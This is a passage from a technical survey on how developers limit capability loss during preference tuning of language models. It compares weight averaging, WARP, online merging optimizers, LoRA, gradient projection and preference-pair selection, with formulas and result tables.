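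Safety can decline in the same way. Hu and colleagues found that toxicity increased as the averaged weights moved closer to the pretrained model's, although scores for hazardous knowledge stayed stable and no average was less safe than the pretrained model. A developer who tuned a model partly to make it safer should add refusal and toxicity tests to the selection table, since a general reward score may not reflect the decline.

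A project on Wolof, a West African language, shows how developers can include SFT in the average deliberately. The developers in *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) first taught existing models Wolof through SFT, then ran DPO on about 234,000 preference pairs, 98 percent of them in English and none in Wolof. After SFT alone, their search over ratios selected 40 percent of the original model and 60 percent of the adapted one. After DPO, the best mixture gave a third each to the original, SFT and DPO models:

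$$\tfrac13\big(\theta_{\text{base}}+\theta_{\text{SFT}}+\theta_{\text{DPO}}\big)=\theta_{\text{base}}+\tfrac23\,(\theta_{\text{SFT}}-\theta_{\text{base}})+\tfrac13\,(\theta_{\text{DPO}}-\theta_{\text{SFT}}).$$

The right-hand side shows that this average keeps two thirds of the change from SFT and one third of the change from DPO. Weighting the three models equally therefore removes twice as large a share of the DPO change as of the SFT change. A developer can choose the two fractions separately by setting them in the right-hand form, but this requires testing a grid of models instead of models along a single line.

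## Merging weights repeatedly during training

A developer can merge weights at intervals during tuning, rather than averaging them once at the end, and continue training from the merged model. Elastic Reset, WARP and the online merging optimizers use versions of this method, and their developers report higher reward than with ordinary tuning. The evidence that repeated merging lowers the alignment tax is much weaker. The WARP experiments mostly measured reward at a given KL distance. In the main tests of the online merging optimizers, plain DPO had not lowered the average benchmark score in the first place.

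### Why merge before training ends

A single merge can only produce models on the line between $\theta_0$ and $\theta$. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, by Keming Lu and colleagues at Alibaba, argues that such a line rarely contains a model better than both endpoints at everything. Merging during training changes where later steps start, so the run can reach models off the line.

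Suppose a developer keeps 30 percent of the weight change from a round of tuning. Under the approximations in the previous section, this keeps about 51 percent of the reward gain but only about 9 percent of the KL distance, which is zero at $\theta_0$ and grows roughly with the square of the share kept. Another round of training can then raise the reward from a point still close to $\theta_0$.

Training again after a merge helps only if the new round changes the weights differently from the first. It might change them in a better way because it starts from the merged weights, where the first round's accidental changes are smaller, but this isn't guaranteed.

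### Elastic Reset

Elastic Reset, published in 2023, is the simplest of these methods. It keeps a moving average of the weights alongside the model in training. After every update, the average moves a small fraction $\rho$ of the way toward the current model:

$$\theta_{\text{ema}}\leftarrow(1-\rho)\,\theta_{\text{ema}}+\rho\,\theta.$$

Every $N$ updates, the training code makes two replacements:

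1. It replaces the model in training with the moving average, $\theta\leftarrow\theta_{\text{ema}}$.
2. It replaces the moving average with the starting checkpoint, $\theta_{\text{ema}}\leftarrow\theta_0$.

The method adds two settings, $\rho$ and $N$. To see what they do in a simplified case, suppose $\rho=0.01$, $N=100$, and each update moves the weights one unit in a fixed direction.

| Round | Distance at the start | Distance before the reset | Distance after the reset |
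|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 37 |
| 2 | 37 | 137 | 61 |
| 3 | 61 | 161 | 76 |
| Many rounds later | 102 | 202 | 102 |

The distance stops growing because the average restarts from $\theta_0$ each time. Without that second replacement, the distance after each reset would keep increasing, from 37 to 74 to 112 units. Real updates change direction, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

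The developers report that the method achieved the best result so far on a small benchmark for translating through an intermediate language, and that it outperformed every baseline on a mock task that rewards positive sentiment in film reviews. They also report that it made a technical question-answering chatbot built from LLaMA-7B both more capable and better aligned.

The central claim for Elastic Reset is that it reaches higher reward with less drift from the initial model in the same number of steps. Less drift is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the model kept its pretrained skills, because distance from the initial model predicted forgetting only loosely in Chen and colleagues' language-model experiments. The chatbot result is a more direct measure of the alignment tax, but it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model.

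Lu and colleagues later used a moving average of the weights as a baseline, citing Elastic Reset. They describe averaging at every update and mention no resets, so the baseline tests only part of Elastic Reset. Its benchmark scores were within 0.3 points of plain DPO's on all three of their models. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a chat model's answers out of 10, it scored higher than plain DPO for two models and lower for the third.

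### WARP

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, combined three kinds of merging in one procedure. The name stands for weight averaged rewarded policies. Each iteration begins from a set of weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$, which is $\theta_0$ the first time, and has four steps:

1. Start $M$ separate reinforcement-learning runs from $\theta_{\text{init}}$, which differ only in the order of the prompts. Each run has a KL penalty, but the reference model is a moving average of that run's own weights.
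2. Merge the $M$ finished models into one by spherical interpolation.
3. Move the merged model most of the way back toward $\theta_{\text{init}}$:

$$\theta_{\text{init}}\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{init}}+\eta\,\theta_{\text{merged}}.$$

4. Use the result as the start of the next iteration.

Here $\eta$ is the share of the merged model, usually 0.3. After the last iteration, the developer can also interpolate between the final merged model and $\theta_0$ to balance reward against distance from $\theta_0$.

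#### The moving reference

WARP moves the reference with the same soft update that Gorbatovski and colleagues applied to DPO. At an update rate of 0.01, the starting weights make up 37 percent of the reference after 100 steps and less than 0.01 percent after 1,000. For most of a 9,000-step run, the penalty therefore barely pulls the model toward its starting weights, and that pull has to come from the last interpolation in each iteration.

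Ramé and colleagues compared the moving reference with a fixed one on Gemma 7B, using REINFORCE. With a fixed reference and $\beta=0.1$, the reward levelled off at about −0.62. With $\beta=0.01$, it reached about −0.46 and matched the moving reference at small KL distances. Without a penalty, the model reached a KL distance of 200 in about 1,000 steps, and the researchers stopped the run. The moving reference with $\beta=0.1$ gave the best overall trade-off between reward and KL distance. The paper gives an update rate of 0.01 in its general setup but 0.1 for this experiment, so a reproduction should test more than one.

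Other researchers have replaced the reference without merging any weights. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports replacing the reference and clearing the optimizer's state to rescue long runs that had become unstable. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), replacing the reference gave better results than lowering $\beta$ on a schedule with the same theoretical optimum.

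#### Spherical merging

For two runs with changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ from $\theta_{\text{init}}$, the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{init}}+\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1+\frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2,$$

where $\Omega$ is the angle between the changes and $\lambda$ is the weight on the second run. The code computes this separately for each of Gemma's 28 layers. Ramé and colleagues found angles close to 90 degrees, which is surprising for two runs that had the same prompts and reward. At that angle and $\lambda=0.5$, both changes get a coefficient of 0.71, whereas ordinary averaging would give them 0.5.

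The larger coefficient matters most for whatever the runs have in common. Write each change as a shared part $s$ plus a part peculiar to that run, $n_1$ or $n_2$. Spherical merging then gives

$$0.71\,(s+n_1)+0.71\,(s+n_2)=1.41\,s+0.71\,(n_1+n_2),$$

while ordinary averaging gives $s+0.5\,(n_1+n_2)$. If the shared part is mainly what raises the reward, spherical merging amplifies it by 41 percent and shrinks the accidental parts. This would account for the researchers' observation that it reached a higher reward than either run, at a slightly greater KL distance than ordinary averaging. With $\eta=0.3$ in the next step, the new starting point keeps 42 percent of the shared part and 21 percent of the rest.

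#### Results

Ramé and colleagues plotted reward against KL distance from the SFT model. Moving the merged weights back toward the initial weights produced models with higher reward at the same KL than the checkpoints of the original runs. Merging more runs, up to five, improved this tradeoff further, as did repeating the whole procedure, although the returns diminished after a few iterations.

The researchers used the same reward model for training and for these plots, and they note that it approximates human preferences well only near the SFT model. They therefore also compared responses side by side. A response gained 0.5 points if it was slightly better, 1 if it was better and 1.5 if it was much better. The other response lost the same number of points, and a tie scored 0. The table gives average scores against two open models.

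| Model | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1 (Google's release) | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with a moving reference | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, iteration 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, iteration 3 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, iteration 5 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

WARP outperforms the single run, but it also used far more training. It used two runs per iteration, each lasting 9,000 steps in the first iteration and 7,000 in the second and third. By the end of the third iteration, this adds up to 46,000 steps, about five times as many as one run of the default length. The table therefore doesn't show how much of WARP's advantage comes from merging and how much from longer training.

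The third-iteration model also beat Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six capability benchmarks. The margins ranged from 1.2 points on MMLU to 11.2 on GSM8K, with MATH, BBH and two coding tests in between. These results are useful for choosing between the two models, but they don't measure the alignment tax, because Gemma 7B 1.1 was tuned with a different recipe and wasn't WARP's starting checkpoint.

Ramé and colleagues assume that KL distance measures how much pretrained knowledge the model has forgotten, but their benchmark table doesn't test this assumption. Their experiments do support the claim that WARP achieves higher reward than a single run at the same KL distance from the SFT model.

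### The online merging optimizers

The methods from Lu and colleagues change the weights differently at every single update. They use the difference between the starting checkpoint and the pretrained model,

$$\tau=\theta_0-\theta_{\text{pre}},$$

which is everything SFT changed. The original idea was to average the updated model with $\theta_0$ after each step. If $\Delta$ is the step that Adam would normally take and $\omega$ is a small merging weight (the paper calls it α), the simplest version is

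$$\theta\leftarrow(1-\omega)(\theta+\Delta)+\omega\,\theta_0.$$

The full version also discards part of each difference before combining them. Lu and colleagues found this unstable and hard to train, and it required keeping the pretrained weights in memory. They replaced it with a simpler rule, which they call OnDARE:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+(1-\omega)\,F(\Delta)+\omega\,F(\tau).$$

$F$ keeps each entry with probability $p$ and sets the others to zero. A variant called OnTIES keeps the largest entries instead of random ones. For each weight, it adds the two terms if their signs match and otherwise uses only the larger. Both variants need values for $\omega$ and $p$ on top of the usual DPO settings, as well as enough memory to store $\tau$. They don't work with LoRA unless the starting checkpoint was also trained with LoRA.

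#### The simpler rule doesn't pull back

The change of formula matters more than the paper suggests. Suppose a weight was 0.40 after pretraining and 0.50 after SFT, and preference tuning has since raised it to 0.56. If the next gradient step is zero, $\omega$ is 0.1 and no entries are dropped, the original rule moves the weight closer to $\theta_0$, to $0.9\times0.56+0.1\times0.50=0.554$, while OnDARE moves it further away, to $0.56+0.1\times0.10=0.57$.

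OnDARE keeps pushing the weights in the direction SFT moved them, even after they pass $\theta_0$, so repeated averaging with the starting checkpoint is an odd way to describe it. The push might still protect skills, through a different mechanism from averaging, if moving further in the SFT direction improves them.

The push is also tiny. The training set, UltraFeedback, has about 61,000 preference pairs ranked by GPT-4, so one pass in batches of 128 takes about 480 steps. With $\omega=5\times10^{-7}$, which gave the best benchmark average, those steps add at most 0.024 percent of the SFT change.

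Lu and colleagues tried settings from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-4}$ on the smallest model, and the worst one cut the benchmark average from about 42 to 7.4. They warn that large values make training unstable. Yet even $10^{-4}$ would add less than 5 percent of the SFT change in one pass, which seems too little to cause such a large drop. Either training ran for many passes or the published rule is incomplete.

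#### Reward and average capability

Lu and colleagues ran DPO on three models and evaluated them on twelve benchmarks in seven categories: mathematics, coding, instruction following, reading comprehension, knowledge, function calling, and whether a reply stays in the right language. The benchmark columns in the table show averages over the seven categories. The single merges combine $\theta_0$ with the finished DPO model.

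| Method | Qwen1.5-1.8B: benchmarks | MT-Bench | Qwen1.5-7B: benchmarks | MT-Bench | LLaMA-3-8B: benchmarks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 41.8 | 4.37 | 57.3 | 6.97 | 57.7 | 7.97 |
| Plain DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 41.8 | 4.59 | 58.4 | 7.18 | 58.0 | 8.04 |
| DPO with the best $\beta$ | 42.2 | 4.59 | 58.5 | 6.95 | 59.0 | 8.12 |
| DPO with random dropping only | 42.1 | 4.62 | 58.3 | 7.07 | 58.2 | 8.18 |
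| Single merge, plain average | 42.0 | 4.56 | 58.2 | 6.90 | 56.8 | 8.15 |
| Single merge, DARE | 42.0 | 4.68 | 58.6 | 7.05 | 58.5 | 8.18 |
| OnDARE | 42.3 | 4.83 | 59.5 | 7.30 | 59.3 | 8.23 |
| OnTIES | 42.1 | 4.74 | 58.9 | 7.10 | 58.0 | 8.20 |

OnDARE has the highest number in every column. Its MT-Bench scores beat plain DPO by 0.12 to 0.24, more than the judge's noise, which the researchers estimate at about 0.05. Its AlpacaEval 2.0 gains on the two Qwen models, 0.05 and 0.28, are smaller than the judge's noise of about 0.5 on that benchmark. Two tables in the paper conflict on whether OnDARE or OnTIES had the larger AlpacaEval gain on LLaMA.

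The comparison with random dropping comes closest to testing the SFT term, since OnDARE with $\omega=0$ is equivalent to that baseline. Adding the term raised the benchmark average by 0.2, 1.2 and 1.1 points. On LLaMA, however, choosing a better $\beta$ alone came within 0.3 points of OnDARE.

The researchers chose the settings for every method by grid search. Some of the lead could come from having more settings to search. The paper also reports no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the scores vary by chance.

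About 70 percent of the improvement in LLaMA's average also comes from one category, which tests whether replies stay in the right language. They did so 48.0 percent of the time with OnDARE and 41.4 percent with plain DPO, a difference of only 16 replies on a test of 244 questions.

#### The skills that DPO damaged

Plain DPO lowered six of the category scores, but it didn't lower the benchmark average of any of the three models, so on average there was no alignment tax to remove.

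| Model and category | Start | Plain DPO | Single merge, DARE | OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, reading comprehension | 52.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 55.7 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, function calling | 70.8 | 67.5 | 73.1 | 65.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, coding | 23.0 | 22.1 | 23.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, right language | 75.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 | 75.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, coding | 39.5 | 39.3 | 39.0 | 38.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, right language | 41.8 | 41.4 | 45.9 | 48.0 |

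OnDARE recovered most or all of the loss in four cases and made it worse in the other two. The single merge scored higher than OnDARE in four of the six. Several of these losses are small enough to be due to chance, so the table doesn't show that merging once is better, but it also gives no reason to think that merging at every step restores lost skills more reliably.

Lu and colleagues also tested less frequent merging on the smallest model, at intervals of 5, 10, 50, 100 and 200 steps. As merging became less frequent, MT-Bench scores fell clearly toward those of plain DPO, while benchmark scores fell less. They conclude that frequent merging matters more for reward than for preventing forgetting.

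The benefit to capability also depended on the loss. With KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad, both optimizers improved the 7-billion-parameter model's benchmark average and its MT-Bench score. With IPO, a variant of DPO, they raised the MT-Bench score but lowered the benchmark average from 58.1 to 57.0 with OnDARE and 57.3 with OnTIES.

The optimizers look most useful when the KL constraint is weak. At $\beta=0.1$, OnTIES and plain DPO gave the 7-billion-parameter model similar scores. At $\beta=0.001$, plain DPO fell to 6.25 on MT-Bench, well below the starting checkpoint, while OnTIES stayed above 6.9. OnTIES also had clearly better benchmark scores than plain DPO at low values of $\beta$. Developers who use a moderate $\beta$ will probably gain less from these optimizers.

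### Related tests from 2025 and 2026

*Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models via Aligned Model Merging* (2025) trained models that handle images and text on a sequence of tasks, and merged the weights after each task. Encouraging each new change to agree with the earlier ones during training reduced forgetting and left the model able to learn. Removing the conflicting parameters after training lowered performance. These results support dealing with conflicts during training, as OnTIES tries to do, but the models learned new tasks from labelled data, not through preference tuning.

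At larger scale, Hu and colleagues report results only for single merges. When they merged the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3 27B in equal shares, DARE combined with TIES scored 67.3 percent on BBH and 49.4 percent on IFEval, while plain averaging scored 67.2 and 51.8 percent. If the merging method matters so little in a single merge, OnDARE's advantage over OnTIES may not carry over to other models.

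The survey *Model Merging* (2026) reports that even single merges have been studied less systematically than their popularity suggests. Repeated merging still needs to be compared, at equal reward, with an ordinary run of the same total length whose final weights are averaged once with $\theta_0$. A developer considering WARP or an online merging optimizer can run that comparison on a small model first.

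## Restricting the updates and selecting the preference pairs

Developers can also reduce the alignment tax by changing which updates training makes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) confines the weight changes to a few directions. Orthogonal gradient projection removes the part of each update that would affect a chosen set of skills. Data selection drops the preference pairs most likely to harm the model's capabilities. LoRA often forgets less than full fine-tuning at the usual settings, but full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate may do just as well. Projection and data selection look promising, though the evidence for each comes only from the team that proposed it.

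### How LoRA limits an update

What LoRA adds to each frozen weight matrix $W_0$ is the product of two smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W=W_0+\frac{c}{r}\,BA.$$

If $W_0$ is $m \times n$, then $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$. The rank $r$ is small, and $c$ is a fixed scale. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a$. For an input $x$, the layer's output changes by $c\,(a\cdot x)\,b$. The change always points along $b$, and an input at right angles to $a$ causes no change, so a skill whose inputs rarely point along $a$ is mostly safe. Each extra rank adds another pair of directions. But the rank doesn't limit the size of the change, so a high learning rate can still do a lot of damage.

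### Whether LoRA forgets less or only learns less

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) established the usual view that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. After instruction tuning on code, models trained with LoRA at rank 64 averaged 0.509 on tests of older skills, compared with 0.414 after full fine-tuning. After tuning on mathematics, the difference was small, with averages of 0.567 for LoRA at rank 256 and 0.559 for full fine-tuning. LoRA also learned less, so it may have forgotten less because it changed the model less.

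Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a small text classifier, on six tasks and comparing models that had learned equally well. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, although it forgot more when the learning rate was high. They traced the forgetting to "intruder dimensions", strong directions in the tuned weights that resemble none of the strong or weak directions in the original weights. In a Llama-2-7B model tuned on mathematics, they shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30 percent of its size, which removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1 percent.

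A wider search across learning rates favours full fine-tuning over LoRA. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B at many learning rates and compared checkpoints from throughout training. In the GPT-2 experiments, when fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. When they kept only the learning rate best for the new task, they reproduced the 2024 result. LoRA's apparent advantage may therefore come from comparing it with full fine-tuning at a learning rate too high for retention.

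Two smaller experiments also suggest that forgetting less can mean learning less. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned new facts with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. On medical questions, the model learned 193 answers and forgot 286 with LoRA, and learned 191 and forgot 264 with full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a much larger difference when BERT, another small text model, learned several tasks in turn. Forgetting averaged 0.6 percent with LoRA and 19.9 percent with full fine-tuning, but final accuracy across the tasks was higher with full fine-tuning, at 64.5 percent compared with 59.5 percent.

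Newer variants of LoRA don't clearly protect old skills better than plain LoRA does. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), plain LoRA had the lowest average forgetting of the restricted methods in 9 of 12 settings. But each method's learning rate was chosen by performance on the new task, so the comparison has the same weakness that Liu and colleagues identified in the 2024 result.

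### LoRA in preference and safety tuning

Most of this evidence comes from supervised training. In preference tuning, LoRA can move a model as far from $\theta_0$ as full fine-tuning does. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that, on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, DPO with rank-32 LoRA and ten times the learning rate ended at a KL distance of 0.038 from the reference, compared with 0.037 for full fine-tuning. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites work in which PPO with LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B, so LoRA doesn't have to sacrifice alignment.

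Training very few weights doesn't guarantee a low tax. Yuan used LoRA and still saw routing losses. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, weight averaging gave a better trade-off than LoRA.

LoRA's clearest success is in safety training for reasoning models. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the refusal data that Huang and colleagues had used to demonstrate large losses in reasoning. They applied LoRA mostly at rank 1 and only in the feed-forward layers. The models became about as safe as fully fine-tuned ones and kept nearly all their reasoning ability, with slight drops on a few tests. Training 16 of the middle layers was often enough.

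Xue and Mirzasoleiman's explanation is that refusing harmful requests requires changing the model in only a few directions, while full fine-tuning changes it in many. In a simplified linear model, they show that any rank beyond what the new task requires damages the old skill, and that the damage is greater when the old skill depends on fewer dimensions. Reasoning presumably depends on many dimensions. LoRA no longer helped when they started from an instruction-tuned model and tried to preserve instruction following. This is a serious limitation because ordinary preference tuning usually starts from such a model.

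### Removing the harmful part of each gradient

LoRA chooses its directions while learning the new task and ignores the old ones. Orthogonal gradient projection, from Sun and colleagues, measures which directions matter to the old skills and keeps the update out of them:

1. Choose a small reference set for each ability to protect. Sun and colleagues used 200 examples of helpful responses and 200 of truthful ones.
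2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each set.
3. Turn these gradients into directions $u_1,u_2,\dots$ of length 1, at right angles to one another. If two gradients are nearly parallel, keep only one.
4. Compute the alignment gradient $g$, from DPO for example, and subtract its component along each direction.
5. Update the weights with what remains:

$$\tilde g=g-\sum_j\langle g,u_j\rangle\,u_j,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\tilde g.$$

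The training code repeats steps 4 and 5 for every batch and recomputes the reference directions every 5 updates for DPO and every 30 for SFT.

Suppose a model has two weights, the reference gradient is $(3,4)$ and the alignment gradient is $(2,-4)$. The reference direction is $u=(0.6,0.8)$, and $\langle g,u\rangle=1.2-3.2=-2$. The projected gradient is

$$\tilde g=(2,-4)+2\,(0.6,0.8)=(3.2,-2.4).$$

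With a learning rate of 0.01, the losses change as follows, to a first approximation.

| Update | Change in the weights | Reference loss | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (−0.020, +0.040) | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Projected | (−0.032, +0.024) | 0 | −0.16 |

Projection keeps 80 percent of the progress on alignment and avoids the harm to the reference skill. Sun and colleagues prove that, among all directions that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order, the projected direction lowers the alignment loss fastest. The formula also removes the component when $\langle g,u\rangle$ is positive, even though the ordinary update would then have improved the reference skill.

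### Why the protection weakens

The guarantee covers only very small steps, because the reference loss is curved. In the example, suppose its curvature is 1 in every direction and the alignment gradient stays the same. If the code never recomputes the reference direction, 100 projected steps move the weights 4 units along a straight line and raise the reference loss by $\tfrac12\times4^2=8$, compared with 20 for ordinary updates. Recomputing the direction at every step would limit the total increase to about 0.1.

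Stale directions also made projection less effective in the experiments. DPO lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 3.33 to 1.57 percent. With projection, accuracy was 1.50 percent when the directions were never updated and 3.35 percent when they were updated every 5 steps. Updating them every 2 steps raised accuracy to 3.49 percent but lowered instruction following from 63.4 to 59.9.

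The optimizer can undo the projection too. Sun and colleagues write their algorithm with plain gradient descent. Adam instead rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its first step depends almost entirely on the gradients' signs. In the example, $(2,-4)$ and $(3.2,-2.4)$ have the same signs, so Adam would take nearly the same first step with or without projection. A developer who uses Adam should check the inner product between the reference gradients and the rescaled step.

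The choice of reference set also matters, since two directions can't represent every skill of a model with billions of weights. SimpleQA accuracy after DPO was 1.94 percent with only the helpfulness examples and 3.17 percent with only the truthfulness examples. But topic isn't always a reliable way to choose examples. In an SFT experiment, a reference set of only school mathematics raised SimpleQA accuracy from 0.79 to 3.44 percent. Perhaps refusal training had made the model decline ordinary questions, and almost any examples with definite answers counteracted that.

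### Results of gradient projection

Sun and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which also served as the baseline. For DPO, they used 10,000 pairs that each matched a preferred refusal with a rejected unsafe response. The table gives averages over their four safety tests and six tests of other abilities. "Replay" adds 10,000 general preference pairs.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: safety | Llama-3.1-8B: other abilities | Qwen2.5-7B: safety | Qwen2.5-7B: other abilities |
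|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.7 | 49.3 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| DPO | 72.9 | 40.4 | 72.6 | 55.3 |
| DPO, then weight averaging | 70.2 | 48.5 | 63.3 | 56.2 |
| DPO with LoRA | 71.5 | 46.6 | 74.0 | 54.8 |
| DPO with replay | 56.5 | 50.0 | 60.9 | 56.0 |
| DPO with projection | 73.8 | 49.2 | 78.9 | 56.5 |

On Llama, plain DPO lowered the average score for other abilities by 9 points, and projection nearly eliminated the loss without reducing safety. Much of the difference came from instruction following, which fell from 67.3 to 41.2 with plain DPO but only to 63.8 with projection. On Qwen, plain DPO caused little alignment tax.

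The table has one result per method, so it can't show whether a different averaging ratio or less replay would have worked as well. The LoRA baseline also looks poorly tuned. Its learning rate was 100 times that of full fine-tuning, whereas *BA-DPO* recommends about ten times and no higher. When Sun and colleagues ran SFT and then DPO on Llama, instruction following fell to 16.8 with LoRA, compared with 43.3 without it. Training in two stages may have made this worse, since Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA causes more forgetting than full fine-tuning when a model learns several tasks in sequence.

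The paper's headline figures for SFT followed by DPO are harder to interpret. On Qwen, it reports an average gain of 42.74 percent with projection and 33.98 percent without. These figures average the relative changes on all ten tests, so a test with a low starting score has a very large influence. With projection, refusals on one set of toxic conversations rose from 16 to 63.6 percent, which accounts for about 70 percent of the average gain.

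The paper reports no error bars, and its tables are slightly inconsistent. For what appears to be the same SFT run with projection, one table gives a helpfulness test score of 89.97 and another 87.07. Projection reduced the losses on both model families, which is encouraging, but the only evidence so far is from Sun and colleagues.

### Choosing preference pairs that do less damage

A developer can also leave the training method unchanged and remove harmful data. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) proposes BALIGN, which scores each pair on three features before DPO begins.

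The first is the reference model's margin, the difference between the average log probability per token of the preferred response and that of the rejected one:

$$\Delta p=\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}.$$

A large positive margin means that the model already prefers the right response. DPO measures progress relative to the reference, so at the first step it gives this pair as much weight as any other. The update then changes the weights but teaches little. With a large negative margin, the model strongly prefers the wrong response, and reversing that preference takes a large change. Kim and colleagues therefore penalise large margins in both directions. In their Llama experiments, a positive margin counts three times as much as a negative one of the same size:

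$$s_{\text{margin}}=0.25\max(0,-\Delta p)+0.75\max(0,\Delta p).$$

The second feature is the difference in length. Standard DPO sums log probabilities over all tokens in a response. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log probability of every token by 0.01. The gap that DPO tries to widen grows by $0.01\times(300-100)=2$, even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better. Pairs like this can produce large updates that carry little information about preferences. Length can't explain every loss, because Yuan's version of DPO averaged over tokens and still damaged routing.

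The third feature is similarity to general text. Kim and colleagues compare the words in each prompt and preferred response with those in examples from capability benchmarks, using TF-IDF, which emphasizes words that are rare elsewhere. They argue that training on text with a similar vocabulary updates the same weights that the old skills use, and is therefore more likely to interfere with those skills. But similar text could also protect them, as replay does.

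To test the features, the researchers sorted Anthropic's preference data by each risk score, divided it into fifths, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on each fifth. In the table, "loss" is the average drop, in percentage points, on five capability benchmarks. "Gain" is the increase in preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

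| Fifth of the data | Margin: loss | Margin: gain | Length: loss | Length: gain | Similarity: loss | Similarity: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 3.20 | 0.95 | 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 | 0.82 | 2.95 | 1.43 | 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 | 1.77 | 2.26 | 0.73 | 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 3.20 | 0.84 | 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 3.12 | 0.85 | 1.67 |

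The margin is the best predictor of damage. The fifth of the pairs with the largest margins caused by far the greatest loss and the second-smallest gain in the table. Length also predicts loss, though less regularly. Similarity to the benchmarks doesn't predict loss, contrary to the argument about interference, but the model learned less about preferences from pairs that resemble the benchmarks.

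BALIGN rescales its three scores to a range of 0 to 1, adds them and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals. For Qwen, it gives the similarity score double weight.

### BALIGN against random selection and the full dataset

In the main experiments, Kim and colleagues kept only 5 percent of the data, about 2,200 pairs, and trained all the weights with DPO for three passes. They also tested a random 5 percent. Each cell gives the capability loss, then the gain in preference accuracy, both in percentage points.

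| Model and data | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

BALIGN lost the least capability in all four experiments and gained slightly more than training on all the pairs. But much of the protection comes from training less. Three passes over the helpfulness data take about 1,030 updates with all the pairs and about 50 with 5 percent of them. Selecting pairs at random achieved between 58 and 97 percent of BALIGN's reduction in capability loss. On the Llama harmlessness data, choosing pairs carefully hardly reduced the loss further, but it raised the gain from 7.0 to 10.8 points.

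The choice of pairs can still matter a lot. Selective DPO, an earlier method that keeps the pairs with the lowest validation loss, also used 5 percent of the data. On the Llama helpfulness data, it gained 5.64 points, more than BALIGN, but lost 5.18 points of capability, almost as much as training on all the data. The model may already rank low-loss pairs correctly, which would fit the result for large margins.

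These results also come only from the team that proposed the method. Kim and colleagues tuned BALIGN's settings by grid search on a validation set, and they took the general text for the similarity score from the same benchmarks as the capability tests. BALIGN might protect skills outside those benchmarks, such as translation, less well. Preference accuracy, like DPO's training margin, is weak evidence about the responses the model writes itself.

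A developer with a large preference dataset can first try training on a random subset, which takes little compute. Another option is to drop only the fifth of pairs with the largest margins, which did most of the damage when Kim and colleagues trained on each fifth separately. They didn't test that milder filter, so the developer would need to compare it with a random subset of the same size.

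## What published training recipes use and what each method costs

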